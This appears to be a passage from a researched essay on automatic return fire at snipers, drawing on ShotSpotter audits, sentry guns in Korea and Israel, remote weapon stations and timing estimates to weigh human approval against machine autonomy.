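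The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers January 2020 to May 2021, when police responded to 50,176 alerts. Officers found evidence of a gun-related crime in 4,556 cases, which is 9.1 percent of all alerts, or 10.9 percent of those with a recorded outcome. ShotSpotter's reviewers had already listened to each sound and judged it to be probable gunfire.

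In *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, SoundThinking, the company that runs ShotSpotter, disputes that the other alerts were false. This is fair, since somebody can fire into the air and leave before the police arrive. But the company also asserts that an alert is digital evidence of gunfire, and an alert cannot be used to check its own accuracy.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* separates unconfirmed alerts from unfounded ones, such as those caused by firecrackers. In June 2023 the police responded to 940 alerts:

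| Outcome | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |
| Unfounded | 47 | 5% |

The share of alerts that were real shootings could therefore be anywhere from 13 to 95 percent. The police department said the true figure was probably above 13 percent because officers may confirm a shooting later, but it did not collect the data to show this.

The auditors also criticised the formula that the city used to judge the system:

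score = alerts / (alerts + missed shootings + shootings dismissed as other noises)

False alarms raise this score because they count as alerts. In Manhattan in February 2022, the system sent 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and dismissed another 5, for a score of 78 percent. If it had also sent 165 alerts about fireworks, it would have scored 90 percent and met its target. Anyone buying an automatic counter-fire gun should ask whether its advertised accuracy has the same flaw.

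More recent findings are similar. Ramjee and Wong said in a June 2026 interview, *Detroit Is Spending Millions on Gunshot Detection Tech*, that police recovered a firearm after 798 of 5,853 alerts, or 13.6 percent. Their study was still under peer review. Detroit's police chief defended the system in Michigan Public's *Detroit takes aim at ShotSpotter* (2026), saying it had led to 256 arrests in 2025. Tuccille (2026), in *Roanoke Removes Gunshot Detectors Months After Approving Them*, cited a think-tank report that put false positives above 80 percent in major cities. The Chicago and New York audits do not support the term "false positives", because most of the alerts in them were unconfirmed rather than proven false.

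City networks are only a partial comparison for a military machine. They detect muzzle blasts across whole neighbourhoods, whereas a locator on a vehicle can be set to respond only if it also detects the crack of a bullet passing nearby, which firecrackers do not make. Police also arrive minutes later, when the evidence may be gone. On the other hand, an automatic gun would have no equivalent of ShotSpotter's human reviewer, who dismisses most of the sounds that the sensors pick up and is supposed to take less than 60 seconds to review each one.

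### Who is there now

Even when the machine correctly identifies the window an enemy fired from, its evidence is slightly out of date, because the gunman can move while the sound of the shot is still travelling to the microphones. StrategyPage's *Weapons* (2004) reported that the smarter Iraqi gunmen fired several shots and then moved before anyone could spot them. If the machine fires at the window after the gunman has left, it can only hit people who are still there.

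The Chicago data give some idea of how hard it is to find the shooter afterwards. Police documented stopping people after 1,056 of the alerts, including seven people after one alert, but recovered a gun in only 152 of these cases. Police made these stops minutes after the alerts, so a machine that returns fire within seconds would do better, but unlike the machine, police could question and search people before deciding who was dangerous. The inspector general's office also found evidence that frequent alerts changed how some officers perceived people in those areas. Automatic fire at a location carries a greater risk, because anyone there could be shot as if they were the shooter.

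Microphones can locate a gunshot, but they can't show how many people are in the room it came from. The gunman may have taken over a family's flat or be firing from a stairwell that the neighbours are using to escape. A more accurate locator reduces the risk of hitting the house next door, but not the risk of hitting a child standing beside him. An infrared camera can detect the muzzle flash without showing who is behind the wall.

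A locator also cannot detect that a gunman has stopped being a threat. If he has been wounded, or has dropped his rifle and put up his hands, the microphones pick up only silence, just as they do when he is reloading. The law protects people who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, but an earlier gunshot does not show whether the gunman is now one of them.

### Drawing fire onto others

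Hilliker warned that an opponent could "spoof" or manipulate a robot, just as they could a human soldier. Automatic counter-fire makes this risk worse because its rule is so simple. If the machine returns fire after every shot, an opponent who learns the rule has some control over where it fires, and may draw its fire onto civilians or allied troops even when the sensor makes no error.

Human soldiers fall for such provocations too, but a soldier may hold his fire because he notices that the street is full of people, or wonders why anyone would shoot from such an odd place. After one incident, a commander can warn every other unit the same evening. Machines running the same software would keep making the same mistake until somebody changed the software or switched the machines off.

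The opponent can also exploit a mistaken shooting. Hilliker expected an autonomous robot to "eventually kill the wrong guy, either a friendly or a civilian", and he expected enemy propagandists and reporters to race to publicise it. In a campaign that depends on the support of the population, this could harm an army more than the sniper does. He still recommended such robots where reducing casualties was more important than avoiding that harm. This is more likely to be true for a machine guarding an empty stretch of desert than for one patrolling Baghdad.

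### Safeguards and their costs

Defenders of automatic counter-fire can answer many of these objections by adding checks. One is to give the machine the position of every friendly soldier, so that it never fires at them. In 2011 the Army hoped to connect its wearable detectors to a digital map, according to Osborn, although the purpose was to show other units where a shot came from. The check requires every friend to carry a working transmitter, which policemen and householders will not have. The positions can also be wrong for ordinary reasons. Tuccille reported that when Roanoke, Virginia, installed 41 gunshot sensors for its police, 30 ended up in the wrong places, partly because somebody had typed "Grange Ave." instead of "Orange Ave."

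The machine would also need a safety margin around each friend, to allow for errors in GPS and in the shooter's computed position. It would not fire at an enemy inside that margin.

No-fire zones have the same drawback on a larger scale. Boomerang lets its users set an exclusion zone to filter out friendly fire, and commanders could draw others around schools, hospitals and police stations. Each zone prevents some terrible mistakes, but the system offers no protection against shots fired from inside it. For example, a detector that filters out all shots from within 50 metres would miss an ambusher at 40 metres. An enemy may also work out where the zones are.

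A second sensor helps a great deal with noise. StrategyPage claimed in 2005 that an infrared sensor would eliminate false alarms altogether, because hardly anything except a bullet flies that fast. Suppose, more cautiously, that an infrared camera catches 90 percent of shots and misreads 2 percent of other events. The machine fires only if the camera and the microphones agree, and their errors are independent. The earlier examples then change as follows:

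| | Microphones alone | Both sensors must agree |
|---|---|---|
| No gunfire except the enemy's | 38 alarms, 49% hostile | 17 alarms, 98% hostile |
| 100 shots by other people | 130 alarms, 14% hostile | 102 alarms, 17% hostile |

When noise is the only problem, the second sensor nearly solves it, but the system misses about two more of the 20 hostile shots. When other people are shooting, the second sensor hardly helps, because both sensors correctly detect their gunfire. The camera also has to be pointing the right way.

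Another option is to wait for more evidence. Denver's police respond to an alert only if it involves three or more shots, matches an emergency call or comes from a known trouble spot, according to Denver7's *Denver leaders are deciding the future of gunshot detection technology*. This saves the police some pointless trips. A military machine that waited for three shots would never fire back at a sniper who fired once and left, and it would let a sniper who stayed take two more shots before it responded.

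The remaining check is to look at where the shot came from. A camera with a strong zoom lens may show a man with a rifle, a policeman in uniform or a family at the window. It may also show only a dark opening, because a good sniper sits well back in the room. Hilliker pointed out that a robot can hold its fire, even while bullets are hitting it, until it has identified the target with certainty. But each second of looking uses up time that automatic fire is supposed to save. If the machine waits for a person to look and answer, it is back under human approval. If software does the looking, it has to judge whether a man holding a rifle is the one who fired, whose side he is on and whether he is still fighting.

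## Aiming the gun and releasing the shot

Whether a soldier or software searches for the sniper, the camera and gun must point at the right place. They are usually mounted on a remote weapon station, a powered gun mount that a soldier aims and fires from a screen. Armies bought these mounts to protect gunners rather than for counter-fire, since a gunner inside a vehicle is harder to shoot than one standing in its roof hatch. Kongsberg, a Norwegian manufacturer, has delivered more than 18,000 of them to the American forces. The standard American model, CROWS (the Common Remotely Operated Weapon Station), carries a machine gun or a grenade launcher, along with a daytime camera, a thermal camera and a laser rangefinder.

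### From a map position to a trigger

If the locator is on the same vehicle as the gun, a direction is enough to start turning the mount. A locator anywhere else has to send the sniper's position, because the sniper is in a different direction from the gun than from the locator. For example, if a sensor is 100 metres to one side of the gun and a sniper fires from 400 metres straight in front of the gun, a gun that used the sensor's direction would be about 14 degrees off and would aim 100 metres to the side of the sniper. The position also has to include height. One storey is about three metres, which is less than half a degree at 400 metres, so a gun given only a map reference could point at the right building but the wrong floor.

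The main cameras on a CROWS share a mount with the gun, so a soldier who zooms in on a window also points a machine gun at it. He measures the distance with the laser. The computer corrects the aim for distance and the target's movement, and the CROWS can follow a moving target by itself. The soldier still has to decide whether the person in the picture is a target and fire the gun.

| Step | Remote gun on its own | Remote gun linked to a locator | Automatic counter-fire |
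|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the source of the shot | Soldier | Machine | Machine |
| Turning the gun and camera | Soldier | Soldier or machine | Machine |
| Correcting the aim | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Checking who is in the picture | Soldier | Soldier | Software, or nobody |
| Firing | Soldier | Soldier | Machine |

The officer who told Singer that a machine could fire a bullet as easily as a laser was right about releasing the shot. The trigger of a remote weapon station already works by an electrical signal, which a computer can also send. But the soldier who presses the trigger also checks the picture, and the computer's signal replaces only the press. Removing the soldier means either finding software that can do the checking or firing without it.

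### Serenity

The US Army linked a remote gun to the locator Serenity, the set of microphones and cameras that can hang from a blimp. Army laboratories worked on the technology for more than a decade, according to the U.S. Army's *Serenity payload detects hostile fire* (2014). In May 2012 they sent FireFly, a smaller sensor that can work with Serenity or alone, to Afghanistan. Serenity later went to the Middle East, mounted on a tethered balloon.

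When Serenity locates hostile fire, it sends the shooter's map coordinates to an operations centre. It also alerts a soldier operating a remote gun such as the Containerized Weapon System, which packs down to the size of a shipping container and can raise a CROWS on an electric mast. The soldier can operate it from up to 1,000 metres away, according to Defense News' *Meet the US Army's Containerized Weapon System* (2016), so he need not be near the gunfire.

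The published accounts differ on whether the software or the operator turns the gun. According to StrategyPage's *Serenity To Silence Snipers* (2015), the software points both the cameras and the weapon, usually a heavy machine gun, at the source of the fire, and the operator can shoot at once. The U.S. Army claimed less, saying that Serenity could automatically direct the balloon's camera to a location but, for the gun, could only "focus the attention" of the operator. Geoffrey Carter, whose company helped develop the system, similarly told Fox News that the sensors pick up the flash and the bang, "and then we cue the operator."

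The Army's account is probably more reliable, since the Army built the system and had little reason to leave out its most impressive feature. If StrategyPage is right, the machine did everything except check the picture and fire. In both accounts, a soldier fired based on his own reading of the screen, within his commander's orders.

The Army has kept buying Serenity. *Logos Technologies Awarded $19.4M by US Army* (2024), a manufacturer's announcement reprinted by ASDNews, also said that the Army Research Laboratory had been shrinking the sensor and flying it on a gyrocopter as a stand-in for a drone. A drone could carry the sensor where there is no balloon or tower, but someone would still have to supply the gun.

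### Proposals to arm the sensor

No published description of REDOWL, the robot that turned towards struck metal at a Washington convention, shows it carrying a gun. McHale, who reported on its launch, wrote that the developers wanted a robot to help "detect, locate, and destroy snipers", but he listed no weapon among its equipment. Glenn Thoren, the project's director, said that the robot would find the sniper and give his range "so the sniper threat can be eliminated", which left someone else to eliminate the threat.

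StrategyPage's *Packbot Gets A Brain* (February 2006) reported that a suggestion to arm the robot so that it could return fire at snipers had been rejected for now. It did not say who made the suggestion, who rejected it, or why. The suggestion may not have been for automatic fire, since a soldier drove the PackBot by remote control and could have fired its gun the same way. The report is therefore poor evidence that the Army considered automatic counter-fire and rejected it.

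The Army's 2007 request for autonomous weapons looks like stronger evidence. Singer quoted it as seeking "[f]ully autonomous engagement without human intervention", but left out the rest of the sentence. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, quoted more of the request in *Governing Lethal Behavior*, a technical report that Schneier (2008) recommended in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*. In the longer passage, the Army asked for armed robots that could attack targets together, with a human operator making the final decision. It also asked bidders to consider full autonomy under conditions that the user would define.

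The request was therefore for human approval, with autonomy as an extra. That is much milder than the clipped phrase, but it still matters, because a company that designs a robot to work both ways has already done the engineering for the version without a person. The customer can choose between the two versions later, perhaps during a war.

Singer also mentioned a 2005 Joint Forces Command report, *Unmanned Effects: Taking the Human Out of the Loop*, which suggested that autonomous robots would be the norm on the battlefield within 20 years. Those 20 years have passed, and the prediction looks wrong for guns that return fire at snipers, because in the published descriptions a soldier still fires the gun.

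### Sentry guns in Korea and Israel

Sentry guns have the same parts as a counter-fire system, but they react to a person crossing a line rather than to a shot, so a sentry gun that acted without approval would be firing first. They are still a useful comparison because manufacturers and armies have had to say publicly whether a person or the machine decides to fire.

South Korea's SGR-A1, made by Samsung Techwin, guards the demilitarized zone on the border with the North. According to Velez-Green's *The South Korean Sentry* (2015), the robot can spot people up to two miles away by day and one mile at night, order them to stop, and fire a light machine gun at up to 800 metres. It can also recognise a man who drops his weapon and raises his hands, which no gunshot detector can do. Samsung's engineers programmed it to treat any human in the zone as an enemy.

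Accounts contradict one another on whether a human or the robot fires. Velez-Green thought the robot could fire unless a human vetoed it, partly because the leader of Samsung's team said in 2007 that the decision to shoot "should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green took this to mean that the robot was able to make the decision. This is weak evidence, since an engineer could say the same of a robot without that ability. A report by California Polytechnic State University for the US Navy's research office is better evidence because it explicitly describes an automatic firing mode.

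Samsung denied that the robot had an automatic mode. The company said in 2007 that a person had to engage a key and then press the fire button, and a spokesman said in 2010 that the robots "cannot automatically fire". Human Rights Watch (2012) also described a robot that fires if a human grants the command. Velez-Green said he could not be sure who was right, and added that neither Samsung nor South Korea could safely admit to an automatic mode even if it existed. An outside observer cannot see whether a robot waits for a key before firing, which makes any promise of human approval difficult to verify.

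Israel's See-Shoot system more clearly requires a person to authorise the shot, although the publicity about it was less clear. JTA's *Israel developing auto Gaza defenses* (2007) reported that the system would "shoot anything" entering a 60-kilometre stretch of the Gaza border, but also that a remote operator would authorise the shot. Schneier (2007), in *Robotic Guns*, called the system "philosophically no different than land mines". Unlike a land mine, however, the system described in the same piece fires only when an operator pushes a button, after someone has verified and authorised the target.

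The Israeli army hoped to get rid of the button eventually, and planned a closed loop, with no human intervention, once commanders trusted the network of sensors. Until then, the 19- and 20-year-old soldiers at the screens needed a commanding officer's approval before they fired.

This interim arrangement seems to have lasted. Aviation Week's *Israel Defends Gaza Border With Remote-Control Guns* reported that observers in a command centre activated machine guns mounted on towers along the fence. Harris (2016) visited a stretch of the border for American public radio nine years after the announcement. Soldiers in an observation room controlled both the camera and the machine gun there, so a person still had to act before that gun could fire.

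Israel later put remote-controlled guns over a refugee camp and in a city in the West Bank. The guns track targets with artificial intelligence and fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022). Tracking keeps the gun on a person after someone has picked him out, which makes the operator's job easier but also removes one more reason for needing an operator.

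Israel's Jaguar, an armed robot vehicle, is closer to automatic counter-fire. The National Interest's *Israel’s Newest High-Tech Border Guard* reported that it can carry sensors that pinpoint the source of incoming small-arms and anti-tank fire, although the army has not revealed how widely it uses these sensors. A Jaguar equipped with them would have both a locator and a gun. The vehicle is "usually" under remote control, so there may be exceptions.

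### Guns against drones

The newest automatic aiming is for shooting at drones. In April 2026 the US Army tested new software on a CROWS at Aberdeen Proving Ground. *Army Armaments Center develops new counter-UAS capability* (Barth, 2026) reported that the gun destroyed small drones while its vehicle was moving. The software, adapted from a helicopter programme, combines data from the vehicle's sensors to keep the gun aimed at the drone. The next tests will use faster vehicles and faster drones.

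Barth called this automated fire control. Fire control is the military term for calculating where to aim, and Barth does not identify in his article who or what released the shots. The name alone is therefore not enough reason to count the test as an autonomous weapon.

Other new systems have a stated role for a human operator. The U.S. Army has been testing a CROWS with a drone-detecting radar on the Paladin, a self-propelled howitzer. It replaces a manual gun and lets soldiers search for and engage targets from inside the closed vehicle. The operator of the Smash Hopper, a small turret from the Israeli company Smart Shooter, aims with a tablet-style controller, according to The War Zone's *Little Radar-Toting Robotic Gun Vehicle Aims To Protect Squads From Drones*. The software finds possible targets, locks on to the one the operator chooses and calculates the point of aim.

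Shooting at a drone by mistake usually destroys only the drone, so an army can accept more errors than it could against people, though falling bullets can still hit someone. This work is relevant to snipers because the Army intends to share the software across its forces, and soldiers use the same mount against human targets. A photograph with Barth's article shows a sergeant on the Texas border in May 2026 watching a CROWS screen for people crossing illegally.

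A better tracker does not determine whom the gun should shoot. But as it takes over more of the work, an army's restraint depends more on a rule about firing, because the machine's technical limits no longer restrict its use.

### What a person in the loop has done in practice

In all of these systems, a soldier formally has the final decision on whether to fire. The best-known evidence on whether soldiers use that authority in practice comes from air defence.

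The Aegis system on American warships has two modes besides Semi-Automatic and Automatic. In Automatic Special, people set priorities, such as destroying bombers before fighters, and the computer decides how to carry them out. In Casualty mode, the computer does whatever it calculates will keep the ship from being hit. People can override the system in all four modes.

The USS Vincennes's combat system was set to Semi-Automatic, its mode with the least autonomy, when the crew approved the shot at Iran Air Flight 655. According to Singer, the crew disregarded plain data showing that the airliner was flying at a steady course and speed and broadcasting a civilian signal. The symbol on the screen marked it as an Iranian F-14, a fighter half its size. The Navy had designed the system for use against Soviet bombers over the open North Atlantic but was using it in the Gulf, which was full of airliners.

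According to Singer, any other ship would have had to ask more senior officers in the fleet for permission to fire. The Vincennes did not, because the Navy had more confidence in a ship with Aegis. So before the airliner took off, trust in Aegis had already removed one human check, by officers who would not have been watching the screen.

Singer found the same pattern in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied planes. The system classified the planes as Iraqi rockets, and the crews had a few seconds to decide. He argued that the crews, like the crew of the Vincennes, were unwilling to overrule a computer they thought was quicker and better than they were.

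In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin explained the Vincennes differently. He attributed the mistake partly to "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe, such as that an attack is coming, and to ignore the rest. He treated this as a human failing and concluded that a robot need not share it.

The two explanations lead to opposite remedies. If the crew deferred to a computer that was wrong, removing the crew would not have saved the airliner, because no one would have been left to question the symbol on the screen. If fear made the crew misread correct data, an automatic system unaffected by fear might not have fired. Both explanations could easily be true at once, since a crew expecting a fighter would be more likely to believe a screen that showed one.

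When a sniper locator reports a shot from a window, the camera turns to it and the operator may see somebody move. He may then shoot because he trusts the locator or because he was expecting a gunman. In either case, he has not established that the person at the window fired.

Arkin's remedy also depends on a machine that nobody had built. Among the unsolved problems he listed was software that could tell fighters from civilians better than people can. Like Singer, he counted on a robot's ability to wait when it is unsure of a target, but a gun that fires back as fast as possible doesn't wait.

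Three aircraft are too few to measure how often people overrule machines, and these cases became famous because the crews got them wrong. When an operator decides not to shoot at a false alarm, the decision usually goes unreported, so judging human checks by accidents alone will always make them look worse than they are.

Unlike these crews, who had to judge a distant aircraft from radar, the operator of a remote gun has a live picture of the place, which the locator did not use. His approval is most useful when he can see something that the machine could not take into account, such as a police uniform or a child. When the picture shows only a dark opening in a wall, he has no information beyond the locator's output, and his approval adds very little.

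### How much the check removes

The difference between approval and veto is easier to see with numbers. Take the earlier invented example in which soldiers, police and householders also fire near the machine. It produces 130 alarms, of which about 112 do not come from an enemy. Under human approval,

wrong shots = wrong alarms × (1 − share the operator catches)

If the operator catches 80 percent of the false alarms, the gun fires at 22 wrong targets instead of 112. But he will also mistakenly reject some of the 18 or 19 real gunmen.

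If the same operator has a veto instead, and decides before the gun fires in only half the cases, he stops 40 percent of the mistakes and the gun fires at 67 wrong targets. His judgement is no worse than before, but the gun now fires when he is late, which it would not do under the approval system. If he trusts the locator every time, as Singer believed the crew of the Vincennes did, the gun fires at all 112 wrong targets under either system.

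How many mistakes the operator catches will depend heavily on how many guns he has to watch. Singer reported that operators who controlled two drones instead of one performed 50 percent worse on average, and that a NATO study called the goal of one operator for several vehicles "at best, very ambitious". At the time, the Army planned for two people to supervise ten ground robots, which would still need their permission to fire. A single control centre could handle up to 15 of Israel's gun towers.

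Velez-Green used this problem as an argument for the veto. If attackers came in waves or at several points at once, he reasoned, operators could not approve targets fast enough and the defence might collapse, whereas a robot that did not wait for approval would keep shooting. He may well be right about a North Korean assault, which is the case he had in mind. But an operator who is too busy to approve each target is also too busy to notice that some of them are refugees.

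He acknowledged that an operator can switch the robot off after it attacks the wrong people, by a signal or by hand, but probably too late to save the first of them. He therefore proposed using such guns only where there are no civilians, and he considered the demilitarized zone such a place. He wrote that a gun of this kind at the US-Mexican border would surely do more harm than good. The proposal for counter-fire, however, began in Baghdad, a city of several million people.

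## How much time there is and what speed can achieve

Singer did not say how many "precious seconds" he thought human approval would take. A rough timeline of a single shot shows how much of the delay comes from the person and how much would remain if the machine fired by itself.

### One shot at 400 metres

If a gunman 400 metres away fires once at a vehicle with microphones and a remote gun, his bullet arrives after 0.50 seconds. The bang, which the computer needs to get a bearing on the gunman, arrives after 1.18 seconds. StrategyPage reported in 2022 that a wearable detector called SWATS computes the direction in a tenth of a second. The mount on the Navy's 2004 prototype turned its cameras to a shot within two seconds, although a mount carrying a heavy machine gun may be slower.

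The operator's decision is the hardest step to estimate. The three seconds allowed for it is an assumption, as is the return bullet's speed of 800 metres per second.

| Step | Time | Basis | Does automatic fire remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bang travels to the microphones | 1.18 s | Speed of sound | No |
| The computer finds the direction | 0.1 s | Reported for SWATS | No |
| The mount turns | 2 s | Navy prototype | No |
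| The operator looks and decides | 3 s | Assumption | Yes |
| The return bullet travels to the gunman | 0.5 s | Assumption | No |

The return bullet arrives 6.8 seconds after the sniper's shot if the operator has to approve the return fire, and 3.8 seconds after if he doesn't. Distance changes both times by the same amount. Ignoring air resistance, they are about 5.5 and 2.5 seconds at 100 metres, and 8.5 and 5.5 seconds at 800 metres.

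Engineers can shorten some of the other steps. Detecting the muzzle flash with a camera instead of waiting for the bang saves 1.18 seconds. Israel's Othello-P, according to StrategyPage, combines microphones with an infrared sensor and detects rifle fire up to 400 metres away. If the mount also turned in half a second, and the operator still took three seconds, the return bullet would arrive after 4.1 seconds, almost as fast as with the automatic gun in the table. An army can therefore get much of the extra speed from better equipment and keep the operator, although the same equipment would make an automatic gun faster too.

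The assumed three seconds could easily be wrong. An operator who sees a man aiming a rifle might need one second. If he sees only a dark window, he might look for ten seconds and still not know. If he has to ask a commander, as on the Gaza border, he will probably take even longer. A ten-second decision would raise the total to 13.8 seconds. But the delays would be longest when the picture is unclear, and in those cases an automatic gun would be firing at somebody it could not identify.

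### Stopping a bullet and answering one

None of these times is short enough to save the person the gunman aimed at. Even if the remote gun were already pointing at the gunman's window and the computer took no time, the gun's bullet would start later than his and have to cover the same 400 metres. Killing him also wouldn't stop a bullet that had already left his rifle.

Interception can save the target because it destroys the incoming weapon. Phalanx, an automatic gun on American warships, shoots at approaching missiles, and C-RAM is its counterpart on land. Some armoured vehicles carry smaller systems that destroy anti-tank rockets just before they hit. If a rocket flies at 300 metres per second from 100 metres away, the crew has a third of a second before it hits. Nobody can read a screen and decide in that time, and a response half a second after launch would be too late to stop the rocket.

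Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, found that at least 30 countries had defensive systems with "human-supervised autonomous modes", in which a person keeps a veto. These modes protect bases and vehicles from attacks that leave a person too little time to respond.

Singer's statement that C-RAM shot down rockets and mortar rounds "without human command" is hard to accept as it stands. He did not document how crews in Iraq used the system. If they used a supervised mode, nobody ordered the individual bursts, but somebody had switched the mode on and could have stopped it. A mortar shell can stay in the air for 20 seconds or more, so there may sometimes have been time for a person to approve the shot. C-RAM is at most evidence that an army will accept a human veto, instead of requiring human approval for each shot, when the target is a shell.

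In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, described similar arrangements in larger systems. Patriot and Aegis have automatic modes for air raids too large for their operators to handle. Both can quickly return to human control, which Work considered especially important when friendly aircraft are in the area. Friendly troops and civilians are almost always nearby in a city, so commanders who applied the same practice to a counter-fire gun in Baghdad would hardly ever switch on its automatic mode.

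Counter-fire also loses its value more slowly than interception. An interceptor that fires half a second too late fails completely, but return fire that arrives after seven seconds instead of four may still hit the gunman before he leaves, stop him from shooting again or frighten others.

### Preventing a second shot

The effect of the operator's three-second delay depends on how quickly the gunman shoots. If he takes an aimed shot every two seconds, he fires twice before the automatic gun's bullet arrives and four times before the bullet from the operator-approved gun does. If he fires every five seconds, only the automatic gun prevents his second shot. If he fires every ten seconds, both guns prevent it.

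Neither gun is fast enough against a burst. The AK-47s in the FightSight trial fired ten rounds a second, a rate at which a gunman empties a 30-round magazine in three seconds.

Automatic fire therefore helps most against someone who stays in one place and fires every few seconds. That fits the gunman Boomerang's developers had in mind, an inexperienced man with an AK-47 whose first shot often missed. According to StrategyPage, such a gunman is even more likely to miss once American infantry are shooting back. So although waiting for human approval allows him two extra shots in the first example, they would probably cause fewer than two casualties. The example also assumes that the gun hits him with its first burst. A near miss might make him duck and give the patrol some time, but the bullets might also go through the wall into the next room.

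### Catching the gunman before he leaves

The gunman only has to leave the place where he fired to escape. If he leaves within 3.8 seconds, both guns fire at an empty space or at whoever is still there. If he stays for more than 6.8 seconds, both have a chance of hitting him. Removing the operator makes a difference only if the gunman leaves between those times.

Some snipers in Iraq reportedly left at once, while others fired several shots first. StrategyPage said in 2022 that a sniper had to "shoot and scoot" to survive against troops with detectors. None of these accounts gives a time in seconds, though the argument about escape depends on a difference of three seconds.

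An invented example can at least show how much the answer depends on the missing data. Suppose that gunmen are equally likely to leave at any moment, and that they stay for m seconds on average. Then

share still there after t seconds = e^(−t/m)

| Average stay | Still there after 3.8 s | Still there after 6.8 s | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 15% | 3% | 12 points |
| 5 s | 47% | 26% | 21 points |
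| 15 s | 78% | 64% | 14 points |
| 60 s | 94% | 89% | 5 points |

In this model, the automatic gun catches at most about 21 percentage points more gunmen than the approved gun, whatever their average stay. The difference is smaller for gunmen who run immediately, because they escape both guns, and for gunmen who settle in, because the approved gun is fast enough to catch them. The real difference could be much larger. If every gunman stayed for exactly five seconds, the automatic gun would catch all of them and the approved gun none. But after a few had died, the others could learn to leave after three seconds.

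The American military had a similar problem with missile launchers that fired and then drove away. After the 1991 Gulf War it developed LOCAAS, a flying weapon that could travel 70 miles, search 62 square miles, and destroy anything that matched a library of approved targets. It did well in tests, according to Work, but the Pentagon never fielded it, because its leaders thought the risk of attacking the wrong target was too high, especially in long searches or over large areas.

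A counter-fire gun would have the advantage of aiming at one spot within seconds instead of searching a whole district. However, a missile launcher is a large vehicle that is still recognisable when it drives away, unlike a gunman who has put down his rifle.

### Gordon Johnson's claim

Singer's claim about deterrence came from Gordon Johnson of Joint Forces Command, who said that "anyone who would shoot at our forces would die." Johnson added that the gunman would probably be dead before he could drop his weapon and run. *Robotics Concepts Take Shape* (Lawlor, 2003) had reported the same words more than five years before Singer did. Johnson led the team behind *Unmanned Effects*, the report on taking humans out of the loop. Singer dated the report to 2005, but Lawlor had already described it in November 2003.

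According to Lawlor's article, engineers could develop machines that would locate a shot to within one metre and return fire within a fraction of a second. Johnson introduced this claim with a condition: "If it can get within one meter, it's killed the person who's firing." Singer left out the condition and added Johnson's remark that the enemy would not give up "blood and guts to kill machines", which comes from a later passage about the American public's reluctance to lose soldiers.

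The condition is harder to meet than it sounds. A bullet that passes one metre from a man misses him, while a grenade would probably hit him and anyone standing beside him. At 400 metres, the sound of the shot and the return bullet together take about 1.7 seconds to arrive, even if the computer and the mount take no time. A man walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 2.5 metres in that time. If a camera detected the muzzle flash and the gun already pointed the right way, he would have only half a second, which is much closer to what Johnson described. But the gun would rarely be pointing at the right window before anyone had fired from it.

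Killing many gunmen, even if not all, might be enough to deter others who heard about it. StrategyPage claims that this happened in Iraq and Afghanistan. It says that fighters who tried sniping at troops with detectors often died shortly after their first shot, and that sniping became less popular after other fighters saw this. The account is plausible but includes no figures. The daily number of sniper attacks in Iraq fell by about 15 percent between 2006 and 2007, when detectors were becoming more common, but too much else changed in the war to attribute the fall to the detectors.

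The soldiers StrategyPage describes used a detector to find the gunman and then shot him themselves. If that was enough to discourage sniping, the case for automatic fire is weaker. Supporters would have to show that returning fire three seconds sooner discourages many more gunmen, and the earlier example suggests that it would do so only if many of them leave within those three seconds.

Johnson also told Lawlor that enemies were certain to get such machines eventually. A gunman who fires his rifle by remote control from the next building loses only the rifle when a machine shoots back. Automatic counter-fire would then deter only people too poor or too badly organised to fire remotely.

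### When the radio link fails

Singer's other argument, that an enemy could disable a robot by cutting its radio link, has some support in a wargame by RAND, an American research organisation. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, found that, compared with fully autonomous robots, remotely operated ones had disadvantages that an opponent could easily exploit.

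The set-up explains much of this result. According to MilitarySpot, the game was set in the Baltic states in the 2030s, and players could control a robot only if they had a clear line of sight to it and were not under electronic attack. Those rules made remote control easy to disrupt. They may be realistic for a war against a modern army, but a sniper in Baghdad is much less likely to have a jammer.

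A link can also be too slow even when it isn't cut. *army robots hunt tanks in project* (2020) describes robots that identify vehicles themselves and send only a short message, because battlefield networks can't carry all their sensor data. But Coffman, an Army official, said that a person always looks at the sensor image before deciding to attack. So the network still has to carry a picture when speed matters most. A single photograph might be enough for some decisions, but it would not show whether a man was raising his rifle or putting it down.

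A gun on the roof of a vehicle is unlikely to lose its link to the operator, who sits underneath and controls it through a cable. The argument for letting a gun fire without approval when the link fails is stronger for a robot or a gun tower far from its operator. Even then, it can hold its fire until the link returns if no soldiers depend on it, because the army risks losing only a machine. The case is probably strongest when soldiers do depend on the gun and could be killed while it waits.

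But if the link is cut, the operator also loses the veto. Scharre and Horowitz note that people often call a machine "fully autonomous" if nobody can intervene in what it does. A supervised gun would fit that description as soon as its link failed, so an enemy with a jammer could choose when to put it beyond human control. According to Lawlor, Johnson's team was unsure how jamming would affect its robots but expected them to complete their missions with some autonomy.

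### The "quickdraw" study of 2004

Singer did not name the Army study, which compared armed robots that had a "quickdraw" response with an unarmed version. *The Robots Are Coming* (2009), another version of his text, says the research "demonstrated the merits" of armed robots with this response, in a sentence that does not mention the unarmed robot. A reader of only that version might reasonably think the Army had compared quick robots with slow ones.

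One possible source is RAND's *Examining the Army's Future Warrior* (2004), a study for the US Army. The date and sponsor fit, and the study examined options including small vehicles and links to indirect fire, such as artillery. But its abstract does not mention a quickdraw, so the match is only a guess. If it is correct, the result comes from a computer simulation of soldiers attacking an enemy position on foot, which is very different from finding a sniper in a city. RAND's main finding was that individual technologies helped moderately and only combinations helped a great deal.

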